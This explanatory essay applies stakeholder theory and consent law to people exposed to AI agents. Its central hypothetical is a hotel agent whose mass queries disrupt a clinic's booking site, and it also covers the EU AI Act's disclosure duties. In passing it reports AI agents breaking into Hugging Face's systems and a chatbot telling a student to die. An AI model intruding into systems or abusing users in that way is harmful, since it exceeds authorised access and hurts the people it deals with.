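# Voluntary and involuntary risk-bearers among the people exposed to AI actions

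## The people exposed when an AI system acts

Voluntary and involuntary risk-bearers are people who stand to lose something from what an organisation does. Voluntary risk-bearers chose to put something of value, such as money, work or trust, into a relationship with the organisation. Involuntary risk-bearers are exposed to risk by its activity without having chosen to be. The terms come from business ethics, where Max Clarkson used them in 1994 to define a firm's stakeholders. They now also apply to AI, because companies hand tasks to AI systems that send messages, place orders and query other computers, and a mistake can harm people who have never heard of the system.

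### A hotel, a linen supplier and a clinic

In a hypothetical case, a hotel's purchasing manager asks an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as sending messages or making purchases as well as answer questions, to arrange a new contract for sheets and towels. The agent negotiates price and delivery days with a linen supplier. To estimate how far the supplier might lower its price, it also sends the supplier's online catalogue thousands of automated queries an hour, one for every combination of fabric, quantity and date. The agent gets the hotel a low price, but its queries also slow the booking site of a medical clinic across town, which runs on the same rented server as the catalogue. Patients have to confirm their appointments on that site by the evening before. Several lose their appointments because the page keeps timing out and the clinic cancels unconfirmed slots.

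Nobody in this story meant any harm, and the manager's instruction was ordinary. Security researchers already worry about such accidents. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. That example is also hypothetical, but it could happen with ordinary technology and a badly set limit.

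The hotel is the agent's principal, meaning a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system ought to follow. The term comes from agency law, which governs people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains that in this law the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything, so Desai and Riedl think the legal terms fit AI by analogy at best.

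AI developers have adopted the word "principal" anyway. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users of those products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names much the same sources of instructions for its models: OpenAI, developers and users. If the hotel's agent ran on a model from either company, its instructions would therefore come from the model's developer, the software firm that built the purchasing tool, and the hotel.

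The supplier and the patients are both outside that chain. The supplier is a counterparty, a person or organisation that an AI system deals with on its principal's behalf. The patients are bystanders, as is the clinic, because the agent's action affects them although they neither instruct the agent nor deal with it. Neither the supplier nor a patient can tell the agent to slow down and expect it to obey. Anthropic distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude should weigh from those whose interests it should weigh, and gives "third parties in the conversation" as an example of the latter. That phrase fits the supplier well but not the patients, who were never in a conversation with the agent. However, Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid broader harms.

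The two differ because the supplier agreed to a deal. Its staff read the agent's messages, answered them and accepted a price. They could have refused, and that would have stopped the purchase, because, as Desai and Riedl stress, an AI agent cannot complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation. The law also gives sellers some protection. If a human agent conceals that there is a principal, or withholds the principal's name, agency law makes the agent a party to the contract too, so the seller has someone to hold to it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that third parties are protected in this way because nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could take the gains from their agents' deals and reject liability for the harms.

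The patients received no offer, so they had nothing to refuse. Agency law can still apply to them, because it also determines when a principal is liable for a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence, that an agent commits. But Desai and Riedl observe that the standard picture of an agent in computer science includes only the software and whoever sets its objective, and leaves out third parties. The legal term "third party" does include both the supplier and the patients, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

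### Risk as a chance of loss

A risk is a chance of loss. A proper description of a risk includes how probable the loss is, how severe it would be, and who would bear it. Multiplying the probability by the severity gives the expected loss, which is useful for comparing risks but leaves out who would bear the loss.

Suppose the hotel can run its agent at two speeds. At the slow speed, the agent sends few queries, and the hotel has a one-in-ten chance of overpaying by £2,000. The fast speed removes that risk but gives each of forty patients a one-in-ten chance of losing an appointment worth £50 to them. The expected loss is £200 either way (0.1 × £2,000 or 40 × 0.1 × £50), so a manager who considers only the total has no reason to prefer either speed, while one who considers only the hotel's accounts will choose the fast one.

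The £50 is a crude figure, because a lost appointment may be a routine check-up that the patient can rebook or a scan that would have found a tumour. Losses also differ in kind. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour in AI agents, separates financial harm from the disruption of public services, such as emergency services and utilities. The hotel's overpayment would be a financial harm, but the clinic's trouble is much closer to the disruption of a service the public relies on, and a price per appointment captures only some of that harm.

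*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 recorded AI incidents with the filings that 328 companies made to the US securities regulator. The regulator requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important, so they have to report a harm to outsiders only if it might cost the company money. Filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 of the incidents. In half of those cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the event or in its next filing. The filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but only 2% of social system harms, the paper's category for harms such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes.

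These percentages depend on how broadly one defines the types. Under the broadest definition, which counts any mention of any AI harm as disclosure, the missing share falls from half to 26%. The clinic's mishap would probably count as a system failure, which filings cover better, but an investor would still read about it as a risk to the company. A filing can be accurate without including an estimate of how many patients might miss an appointment.

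The same researchers use the term "AI subject" for anyone affected by the use of an AI system. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80%. The term covers both the student, who was using the chatbot, and the outlets, which lost readers because Google changed its own product. It would also cover the linen supplier and the patients. The term therefore identifies who bears a risk, but not whether they chose to deal with the system.

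Being exposed to a risk is also different from suffering the harm. If forty patients each have a one-in-ten chance of losing an appointment, all forty are exposed, but only about four will lose one. Most of the others will never know they were at risk, because the booking page loaded for them on the third try. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, similarly distinguishes an AI incident, in which harm occurred, from an AI hazard, in which it could have. Allmendinger and colleagues followed that distinction when they screened news reports and kept only events in which someone or something came to harm. Their total therefore leaves out exposure without harm, such as when an agent slows a hundred booking sites at three in the morning and no patient is awake to notice.

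The difference between exposure and harm affects when a rule can apply, as well as how many people are counted. The hotel exposes the patients when it sets the agent's speed, before anyone can know which four will lose out. A rule about exposure can apply then, but a rule about harm can't apply until someone has missed an appointment.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

In ordinary business use, a stakeholder is a person or group with a stake in what an organisation does. *Stakeholder Theory*, by Phillips, Barney and colleagues, lists the usual ones: customers, suppliers, employees, financiers, communities and management. It describes them as groups that have a legitimate interest in the firm's activities and on whom the firm depends. The linen supplier falls under "suppliers". The patients could be included only under "communities", and the hotel does not depend on them for anything. *Stakeholder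 Theory* acknowledges that the boundaries of the theory remain contentious.

One of those authors, R. Edward Freeman, had defined a stakeholder far more broadly in his 1984 book *Strategic Management*, as any person or group that "can affect or is affected by the achievement of the organization's objectives". In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) call this one of the broadest definitions in the literature and say that it could include virtually anyone. They note that the effect need not run in both directions and that no contract or transaction is necessary. Patients with no power over the hotel can qualify simply because it affects them.

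Read literally, Freeman's 1984 sentence fits side effects awkwardly because it refers to the achievement of the organisation's objectives. The hotel's objective was cheap linen. The patients lost their appointments because of how the agent pursued that objective, and would have lost them even if the supplier had turned the hotel down on Friday. A simpler version, which Freeman published with Daniel Gilbert in 1987, drops the reference to objectives and defines a stakeholder as one who can affect or is affected by a business. That definition includes the patients, and it seems closer to how most people read the original.

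A definition this broad is a sensible starting point because it excludes nobody at the outset, but it gives a manager little further help. A rival hotel that must now match lower room rates is a stakeholder too, and so is the bank that lent the money for the towels. Mitchell and colleagues call the broad view "bewilderingly complex for managers to apply" and list several narrower definitions from other writers. Some include only groups without whose support the organisation would cease to exist, while others include only those who hold a contract with it. Both would exclude the patients. Clarkson's definition, based on voluntary or involuntary risk, is also fairly narrow, but it can include them.

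### Two questions about protection

Can we distinguish voluntary from involuntary risk-bearers when the risk comes from an AI system? If so, should the amount of protection a person gets depend on which group they are in?

The first question is harder than it looks in the hotel case. The supplier, unlike the patients, dealt with the agent, but it may not have known that it was haggling with software, or may have had no other buyer that month. Anyone devising a test of voluntariness has to decide whether such facts matter. Answering the first question would still not settle the second. Someone might hold that the hotel owes everyone the same care because a £50 loss counts the same whoever bears it, or that it owes the patients more because they agreed to nothing and stood to gain nothing from the price of towels.

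"Protection" may mean a lower permitted risk. For example, a rule could let the agent run a one-in-ten chance of costing the supplier some profit, but only a one-in-a-thousand chance of knocking out a stranger's booking site. In practice, that limit might be a cap on queries per minute. OpenAI wants its models to control their real-world side effects carefully when they fill in the details of a task on their own, which is a step towards such a limit but doesn't specify a number.

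Protection may also mean a duty to warn people, or a stronger duty to ask them first. A patient whom the hotel has to ask can say no, while one who is only warned can telephone the clinic instead but cannot stop the hotel from going ahead. Anthropic's revised usage policy, effective 12 November 2026, contains the weaker duty. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, businesses that use Claude for decisions affecting people's health, finances or essential services must tell those people that they are using AI. Such a rule probably would not have helped the patients, because the hotel's agent was making decisions about linen and nobody at the hotel knew that the patients existed.

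Finally, protection may mean a right to compensation after harm. That right is of little use to someone who cannot find out whom to claim against. Chocron and colleagues point out that the operator of a service strained by an agent can see the traffic but not whose account is behind it, while the company hosting the model has the account records but no easy way to know which to search. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source.

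The clinic's patients are a step further removed, since all they see is a page that will not load. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it studied, but that those people rarely received notice or any means of challenging what the agent had done. It concludes that the person who grants permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. In this case, the hotel's purchasing manager granted permission, while the person who needs a remedy is a patient at home who has had an appointment cancelled and probably blames the clinic.

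## Stakeholders as risk-bearers, and the primary and secondary groups

### Clarkson's definition

Max Clarkson, who directed a centre for business ethics at the University of Toronto, set out his definition in a paper for a 1994 Toronto conference on stakeholder theory. The paper circulated as an unpublished manuscript, but Mitchell and colleagues quote the key passage. Clarkson wrote that voluntary stakeholders "bear some form of risk as a result of having invested" in a firm "some form of capital, human or financial, something of value", while involuntary stakeholders "are placed at risk as a result of a firm's activities". He added that "without the element of risk there is no stake" for either group.

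A stake in this sense is only something that a person can lose. Orts and Strudler, in *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory* (2002), cite a dictionary that gives the word "stakeholder" almost the opposite meaning, an independent party who holds the money while other people bet and who therefore can't lose any. They also mention the poker player, who has a stake in the game because he has put money into it. Clarkson's voluntary stakeholder resembles the poker player, while his involuntary stakeholder is more like someone whose savings another player has bet without asking.

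In the hotel case, the linen supplier becomes a voluntary stakeholder once it invests in the deal, for instance by weaving the hotel's crest into four hundred towels that no other buyer would want. Human capital includes work and skill, so a receptionist who has spent two years learning the hotel's peculiar booking system has also invested. The clinic's patients have invested nothing in the hotel, but they are involuntary stakeholders because queries from the hotel's agent put their appointments at risk.

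Freeman's broader definition, which counts anyone who can affect the firm or is affected by it, would include all of these people. It would also include a travel writer whose review could halve the hotel's bookings but who has nothing at stake in it, and a passer-by who just enjoys its Christmas lights. Clarkson's definition excludes both. But it doesn't require a stakeholder to have power, so the patients qualify even though they pose no threat to the hotel.

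Mitchell and colleagues class this definition among the narrower ones, but it may be wider than it looks. When a hotel cuts its prices, a rival risks losing bookings. Cutting prices is one of a firm's activities, so the rival also seems to be an involuntary stakeholder.

The passage also sets no minimum level of risk. The hotel's agent would cause about four of the forty patients to lose an appointment. An AI model that gives each of four million people a one-in-a-million chance of the same loss would also cause about four people to lose one. If any chance of loss creates a stake, all four million are stakeholders, and the definition is nearly as hard to use as Freeman's. An organisation would have to choose a threshold of probability or severity. That choice matters more for the developer of a widely used AI model than for a hotel, because the developer can expose very large numbers of people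 to very small risks.

### Risk, claims and power

Mitchell and colleagues objected that Clarkson's use of risk appears to narrow the field to people with legitimate claims, regardless of their power over the firm. Their own theory uses three attributes: a stakeholder's power over the firm, the legitimacy of its relationship with the firm, and the urgency of its claim. The travel writer has power but no claim on the hotel. The linen supplier has a legitimate relationship with the hotel and some power, because it can refuse to sell. A patient who has until this evening to confirm a scan has an urgent and legitimate claim but no power, and is what Mitchell and colleagues call a dependent stakeholder. Greenwood and Van Buren (2009) explain in *Corporate social accounting as stakeholder risk management* that dependent stakeholders have to rely on more powerful allies or on managers' goodwill.

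The objection is a good one if the aim is to predict whom the hotel's manager will call first. The manager would probably call the travel writer within the hour and would not call the patients. But Mitchell and colleagues say this part of their theory describes whom managers do attend to, and that they are not arguing for attention to any particular class. A definition meant to identify who could get hurt does not fail just because managers ignore some of those people. Orts and Strudler doubt that the three attributes settle who is a stakeholder at all, and write that, if anything, the attributes illustrate the conceptual problems of broad definitions.

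Clarkson probably did not mean risk as a stand-in for a legitimate claim, either. Greenwood and Van Buren report that he distinguished a stake based on risk from a claim, and held that only the stake makes someone a stakeholder. A patient who blames the clinic for the slow page has a stake in what the hotel's agent does, even though she makes no claim on the hotel. Someone who threatens to post false reviews unless the hotel pays him makes a claim but has no stake.

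Clarkson loosened his definition a year later. In his 1995 article, as quoted in Mitchell and colleagues' table of definitions, stakeholders are those who "have, or claim, ownership, rights, or interests in a corporation and its activities". A claim is enough under that wording, so a campaigner who demands a say in the hotel's expansion plans is a stakeholder even if she lives two hundred miles away and has nothing at risk. The 1994 wording suits the bystanders of AI systems better, because many of them will never know enough to claim anything.

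Some writers hold that nobody can be a stakeholder without an actual relationship with the firm. Mitchell and colleagues disagree, because a potential relationship can matter as much as an existing one. They credit Clarkson with "somewhat" covering potential relationships, since he includes people who have something at risk that they did not willingly place there. "Somewhat" seems right, because his definition covers only some of the people who might be affected. It includes the patients, who have no dealings with the hotel, because the agent's queries are already reaching the server that runs their booking page. It leaves out someone who will register with the clinic next spring, because she is not yet at risk. Including her would require a definition like that of Mark Starik, another writer in Mitchell and colleagues' table, who counts anyone whom an organisation might influence.

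### What later writers changed

*What is the corporation?*, the opening chapter of a 2002 book by Post, Preston and Sachs, describes a corporation as the centre of a network of constituents who each contribute to its performance and expect some benefit, or at least no uncompensated harm. The chapter keeps the words "voluntarily" and "involuntarily" but applies them to these contributions, whereas Clarkson's involuntary stakeholders only bear risk.

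The hotel's agent used capacity on a shared server that the clinic's patients needed that evening, and the hotel got cheaper linen partly as a result. On this view the patients, though bystanders, contributed to the bargain without knowing it or being paid.

Post, Preston and Sachs want managers to deal with such harms themselves, because the alternatives have serious weaknesses. Regulation has often proved costly and only partly effective. Lawsuits come after the event, so they prevent harm only when a large penalty deters other firms. Managers could often reduce the harm more cheaply, but only if they had a motive, which the three call "a big 'if'". The hotel manager could cheaply slow the agent down, but she has no motive to do it because she has never heard of the clinic's server problem.

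Orts and Strudler agree that stakeholder theory usefully draws attention to the economic interests of groups other than shareholders, but they argue that it cannot supply credible ethical principles for matters that don't directly involve people inside the firm or people who transact with it. Their main example is the natural environment. They cite the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that trees, mountains and salt marshes have no experiences and so cannot suffer, but they still think that firms have a moral obligation to respect nature that goes beyond human interests. If a stake is something that somebody can lose, these parts of nature seem unable to have one.

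The patients are an easier case than the salt marsh because they clearly have something to lose. But they are still outside the firm and its transactions, where Orts and Strudler think stakeholder theory no longer provides principles. Clarkson's definition can include the patients as involuntary stakeholders, but it doesn't determine how much care the hotel owes them.

Greenwood and Van Buren define stakeholders by their moral claims on the firm, not by risk, but they draw on Clarkson's work to ask who manages the risks that stakeholders bear. They observe that in business, "stakeholder risk management" usually means a firm protecting itself from trouble its stakeholders might cause. They use the phrase instead to mean stakeholders protecting themselves from risks the firm creates. Shareholders already have financial accounts for this purpose, and Greenwood and Van Buren want other groups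 to have comparable information.

Greenwood and Van Buren's two main examples are low-wage workers and poor communities near environmental hazards. The workers have contracts whose terms they could not negotiate, and many of the residents have no contract at all. Greenwood and Van Buren also mention car-parts suppliers in Australia who disliked Toyota's system for rating them but believed they would lose the business if they refused it. A contract is therefore weak evidence that someone took on a risk willingly.

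For communities, they recommend reports on individual sites, because a figure for a whole company is of little use to someone who lives beside one plant. A developer's worldwide count of incidents would likewise not help the clinic much, since it needs to know that one agent is slowing one server.

An earlier paper, *Stakeholder Risk as Experienced by Non-Shareholder Stakeholders* (Davis and Van Buren, 2007), compares shareholders with other stakeholders more directly, by the nature of their risks, their awareness of them, their ability to avoid them and their ability to secure compensation. Clarkson's split counts both the supplier and a shareholder as voluntary. These four comparisons can separate them, because a shareholder might sell his shares in a minute, while the supplier would still have four hundred crested towels.

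### Groups a company cannot do without

Clarkson's other distinction comes from his 1995 article *A Stakeholder Framework for Analyzing and Evaluating Corporate Social Performance*, which drew on more than seventy field studies of companies. A primary stakeholder group is one whose continuing participation the company needs to survive. He counted investors, employees, customers and suppliers as primary, together with the governments and communities that provide infrastructure and markets. A secondary stakeholder group affects the company or is affected by it, but does not transact with it and is not essential to its survival. His examples include the media, which can turn public opinion for or against a company.

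The article treats the firm as "a system of primary stakeholder groups", a phrase that Orts and Strudler quote. If one of those groups withdrew, the firm would soon cease to exist.

A bank's borrowers are primary stakeholders because, as a group, they keep it in business. The people it turns down for a mortgage are secondary, because they have no loan with it and it can survive without them. But the refusal may change such a person's life far more than a loan changes the life of an average borrower, so secondary stakeholders don't necessarily have less to lose.

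Combining the two distinctions gives four positions.

| | Voluntary risk-bearers | Involuntary risk-bearers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary groups | Investors, employees, customers, suppliers | Host communities |
| Secondary groups | A shopkeeper who opens next to the hotel to sell to its guests | Most bystanders of AI systems, such as the clinic's patients |

Most of the people in the hotel story are either both primary and voluntary or both secondary and involuntary. The categories overlap because people usually put something into a firm by dealing with it, and a firm depends mostly on groups it deals with. Host communities and the shopkeeper show that "primary" does not mean "voluntary", though the overlap makes the two easy to confuse.

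A hotel cannot run without the town's roads and water supply, so the host community is a primary stakeholder. But a resident who lived there before the hotel opened did not choose to live with its delivery lorries. The same is true in a town where an AI developer builds a data centre that depends on the local electricity grid. If the council approved the data centre, the community's representatives agreed to it, but a resident who voted against them did not.

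The shopkeeper has put her savings into a shop that will fail if the hotel closes. She chose that risk, but she has no dealings with the hotel, which would survive without her. A similar case in AI might be a trainer who has no contract with an AI developer, spends a year writing a course on one of its products, and loses the work when the developer withdraws the product. Clarkson wrote of investing in a firm, so counting either of them as a voluntary stakeholder stretches his words a little. That may be why this part of the table has so few entries.

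The table leaves out the media because a newspaper that reviews the hotel may have nothing to lose from it. Such a newspaper is a secondary stakeholder under the 1995 definition but not a stakeholder under the 1994 one. A news organisation can still have a stake in another company. Some Turkish outlets, for example, had a stake in Google and lost most of their traffic when it changed its search algorithms.

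### The supplier that sells once

The two 1995 definitions do not cover a group that transacts with a company but is not essential to it. A group is primary if the company depends on it, whether or not they transact. A group is secondary only if the company neither depends on it nor transacts with it.

The linen supplier seems to be in this position. Suppose it sells to the hotel once, and ten other firms could have filled the order. It is not secondary, because it transacted with the hotel, but it does not look primary either, because the hotel could easily have done without it.

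Clarkson, however, classified stakeholders in groups with similar interests, such as employees or customers, and asked whether the company could survive without each group. The hotel can survive without this supplier, but it needs suppliers as a group, so this supplier can reasonably be read as primary because it belongs to that group. The same reasoning has to apply to customers, since a hotel can survive losing one guest.

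The test of whether a firm can do without a group works only if there is a rule for drawing the groups. The hotel could easily do without a group as narrow as "firms that have sold it towels once". But Post, Preston and Sachs argue that a corporation's legitimacy, its "license to operate", depends on meeting the expectations of an increasingly numerous and diverse array of constituents. If that array includes the general public, the hotel can't do without the public. The clinic's patients would then be primary, as would everyone else, because they are all members of the public.

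The most natural rule is to group people by their role in the company's business. Under this rule, the linen supplier is primary because it has a role in the hotel's business, and the patients are secondary because they are members of the public, which isn't such a role.

Even that rule fails when an AI agent acts for a private individual. Suppose someone's agent buys a used bicycle from a stranger. The seller is a counterparty, but the buyer is not an organisation, so it makes no sense to ask whether she could survive as a going concern without bicycle sellers. That question can apply only to one of the companies behind the agent.

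### Which company has to survive

An AI agent usually has several such companies behind it. The hotel's agent has three: the model's developer, the software firm and the hotel itself. Clarkson wrote about one corporation at a time, so his test has to be applied to each company separately, and the answers differ.

The linen supplier belongs to a group that the hotel needs and the software firm may need too. Desai and Riedl point out that an agent cannot complete a purchase without the seller's cooperation. A firm that sells only purchasing agents would therefore go out of business if every seller refused to deal with software. The model's developer could probably survive by selling chatbots and coding tools. The same supplier can therefore be primary for the hotel and the software firm but secondary for the developer. The patients are secondary for all three companies but primary for the clinic,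 which exists to treat them.

A claim that some group is "a primary stakeholder in AI" is therefore incomplete without a named company. The choice of company can also change the result in a developer's favor. A developer that considers only its own survival will classify nearly everyone its customers' agents deal with as secondary, including people those customers depend on.

The same person can also bear a risk voluntarily in relation to one company and involuntarily in relation to another, though this happens less often. The supplier chose to deal with the hotel but may never have heard of the developer. The patients did not choose to deal with any of the three companies.

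### "Secondary" in research on AI

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) defines stakeholders by their relation to an AI system rather than to a firm. It cites Clarkson's 1995 article for the idea of a secondary stakeholder, but its working definition covers people who influence AI systems broadly and lack a direct contract with one. Its primary stakeholders are the people whom a system clearly and directly affects, such as parents in research on child-welfare algorithms. Under Clarkson's test, whether those parents were primary stakeholders would depend on whether the agency that runs the algorithm could survive without them.

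The change moves some people from one group to the other. Developers train language models on web pages, Wikipedia articles and forum posts, and without the people who wrote them there would be little to train on. These writers as a group look primary under a survival test, but Ajmani and colleagues call them secondary because they contribute without a formal contract. The clinic's patients are secondary for Clarkson but fall outside the working definition, since the agent affected them and they had no influence on it.

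For the study, Ajmani and colleagues interviewed twelve people (three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers) for about an hour each. They analysed the interviews using a ladder adapted from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 work on citizen participation. The lowest rung is being informed, the next is consent, and the highest is agency, meaning the capacity to shape the outcome of one's participation. Each rung requires the ones below it, so uninformed consent does not count.

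The study describes three typical figures based on its interviews. The first is the reluctant data contributor, who would withdraw her data if she knew how companies used it and had the chance to refuse. Sabrina, as the study calls her, moderates an online community without pay. She knows that language models are trained on the community's posts, and she objects. She can opt out only by leaving a community that matters to her, and she does not want anyone to treat her staying as agreement. She said that many of her fellow moderators do not think about the matter at all.

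The second figure is the activist, who tries to win information, consent and agency for other people. Katie used to label images for pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. She stopped when she was given a job tagging photographs of border crossings and realised that her work might be used for purposes she opposed. She now campaigns for data workers. She told the interviewers that most data workers skip long consent forms because time spent reading costs them money.

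The third figure is the well-intentioned practitioner, who can inform and consult a few dozen research participants but not the millions of people whose writing ends up in a dataset. Maddie, a researcher at a non-profit, posts articles that explain language models to the public. She finds the effort hollow because she cannot tell whether the articles reach the people whose data she uses.

Fiona, a paid content moderator, does not fit neatly into either pair of categories. She had a contract and had agreed to work that her employer described as slightly challenging. The work turned out to include watching graphic videos of a war in her home country, and she did not realise that it was training an AI system. She is a primary stakeholder in her employer's business because it needed moderators, but although she chose the job, she did not choose to watch those videos. Falen, who labels mental-health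 conversations for an AI company, also handles distressing material, but her employer lets her refuse a session and gives her another.

Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, and Ajmani and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, which probably brought in people with stronger views than most. Every interviewee also had to have taken part in AI as a researcher, developer, advocate or data contributor within the previous two years, a more important limit for the question of bystanders. A patient of the clinic would not have qualified just by losing an appointment. The study is therefore better evidence about people like Post, Preston and Sachs's involuntary contributors than about people whom an AI system merely happens to harm.

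### What each distinction measures

Involuntary risk-bearers can become voluntary ones without becoming primary stakeholders, which suggests that the two distinctions are independent. Suppose the hotel writes to the forty patients before it starts the agent, explains the one-in-ten risk and asks whether they mind. All forty freely agree, out of goodwill towards a struggling local business. They are now voluntary risk-bearers, but they are still secondary stakeholders because the hotel does not trade with them or depend on them.

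Now suppose the hotel never writes, but becomes a guest house for people having treatment at the clinic and comes to depend on them for its income. The patients are now its customers and therefore a primary group. They are still involuntary bearers of this risk, because nobody told them about the queries when they booked.

Risk-bearers are voluntary or involuntary according to how they came to bear the risk, and groups are primary or secondary according to how much the organisation depends on them. Neither distinction measures the size of the risk, since each patient has the same one-in-ten chance of losing an appointment in both versions.

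Dependence gives a manager a selfish reason to be careful. A guest house that depended on the clinic's patients for its income would slow its agent down on the first evening that guests complained about the booking page. The hotel in the original story loses nothing when a patient misses a scan, so it would need some reason other than its own survival to slow the agent down.

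## When exposure to an AI system counts as voluntary

Clarkson classes stakeholders as voluntary if they have invested something. Courts and moral philosophers usually look for consent instead, because consent can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong someone. Investment and consent often occur together, but either can be present without the other.

Suppose a hotel receptionist has invested two years in learning the hotel's booking system, and the hotel now lets an AI tool answer guests' complaints under her name without telling her. A guest who gets a rude or false reply will blame her. Clarkson would count her as a voluntary risk-bearer because she chose to work there, but she never agreed to this risk.

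Conversely, the clinic's patients might agree to the hotel's risk out of goodwill, without investing anything. Read strictly, Clarkson's wording would still make them involuntary risk-bearers, which seems wrong because they could have refused. Investment is decent evidence that someone wanted a relationship, but little evidence of which risks she accepted as part of it.

### Knowing of a risk and accepting it

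The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* means that no injury is done to a willing person, and it goes back to the Roman jurist Ulpian. In English law it is a complete defence, so a defendant who proves it pays nothing. The defendant has to show that the claimant knew the nature and extent of the risk and, by words or conduct, gave up any claim for damages. Knowledge alone isn't enough, a rule lawyers express as *sciens non est volens* (knowing is not volunteering).

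In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver injured her instructor. He knew that learners crash, but before agreeing to teach her he had asked whether her insurance covered him. The defence that he had accepted the risk failed, because by checking the insurance he had shown that he was not giving up his claim. In *Morris v Murray* (1990), a man who had been drinking accepted a flight from a drunk pilot, drove him to the airfield and helped him start the engine. The Court of Appeal held that the passenger had accepted the risk.

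A person can know that AI systems make mistakes without agreeing to bear the risk. Most people now know this, so if knowledge counted as acceptance, nearly everyone would be a voluntary risk-bearer and the category would be useless. A traveller who has read about chatbots inventing facts and then asks an airline's chatbot about refunds has not agreed to pay for its errors.

Tort law, the philosophy of consent and safety regulation together suggest five conditions for fully voluntary exposure. The person must know that an AI system is involved, know the risk, have a reasonable alternative, be able to leave, and accept that specific risk rather than risk in general.

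### Knowing that an AI system is involved

People who know they are dealing with software can guard against the errors it tends to make. If the linen supplier knew that an AI agent had ordered 4,000 towels for a hotel with sixty rooms, it might call the hotel before making them.

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names. They must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) apply this to AI agents that make bookings, negotiate or conclude contracts, and also require an agent to disclose whom it is acting for. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague label such as "assistant". If a provider can't tell in advance whether its agent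 will deal with people, it must build the agent to disclose that it is AI wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter them. The duty also covers people who represent a company. If a hotel's agent buys from a supplier, the supplier's sales staff should learn that the buyer is software working for the hotel.

The duty has two exceptions. The first covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, but not those that the public uses to report it. The second applies where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. The Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" and points out that people may know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one.

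Article 50(1) doesn't help the clinic's patients because it covers only direct exchanges with people. The guidelines exclude calls between machines when the output isn't meant to reach a person, such as the hotel agent's catalogue query. The duty therefore helps counterparties far more than bystanders.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists only one grace period: providers whose systems were on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has no grace period. The Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems but did not change the August date, according to the law firm Cobalt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a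 company's worldwide turnover.

The duty never depended on the guidelines, whose status was less settled at first. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated in July that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now offers translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

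### Knowing the risk

The legal defence of volenti, or voluntary acceptance of risk, requires that a person knew the nature and extent of the risk. A notice that reads "you are chatting with an AI system" doesn't describe what could go wrong. The standard is hard to meet for AI agents because even the people running one may not know what it will do.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem that affects users. Someone installing an ordinary phone app can see a list of the data it needs, such as her location or her contacts. An AI agent works out its steps as it runs, often from what other software sends it, so nobody can list in advance all the data it will need. The same is true of its side effects, such as the slow booking page at the clinic.

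A sensible standard for consent is that the person knows what kinds of loss are possible and roughly how likely and how bad they are. Requiring an exact probability would rule out almost all consent. A patient who knows that she has about a one-in-ten chance of losing her appointment knows enough, even if she doesn't know how the system works. People can also consent to unknown risks, as volunteers do when they test unfinished software, but they have to know that the risks are unknown.

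### Alternatives and exits

Agreement means little if refusing would have been dreadful. In *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, Dougherty (2020) defends what he calls the Subjective Principle, which holds that consent is invalid if a person gives it because she believes that refusing will or might bring a penalty that would wrong her. Because the principle depends on her belief, a bluff can invalidate consent just as a real threat can. For example, someone who dances at gunpoint is coerced even if the gun isn't loaded.

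Consent given to avoid a legitimate penalty can still be valid. Dougherty imagines a coach who will cut a player from the team unless the player takes a steroid test. The player agrees to the test only to keep his place, but his consent is valid because the coach is entitled to drop him for refusing.

The principle can disadvantage whoever receives the consent. Suppose the linen supplier agrees to deal with the hotel's agent because it wrongly fears that the hotel would otherwise slander it to other buyers. The hotel has made no threat and doesn't know about the fear, yet under the principle the supplier's consent is invalid. Dougherty admits that his view has this drawback and that his argument for it is not conclusive. The result seems right for classifying risk-bearers, because the supplier can be at risk against its will even when the hotel is blameless.

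Many bad options involve no threat. A supplier with no other buyer this month is in a weak position, but nobody is penalising it. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, warns that if every background injustice could invalidate consent, almost no real-world consent would be valid. In one of his examples, a man agrees to pay a bodyguard because a thug has threatened to beat him up. The man plainly owes the bodyguard the money. If he had paid the thug the same sum to avoid the beating, his consent would have been invalid.

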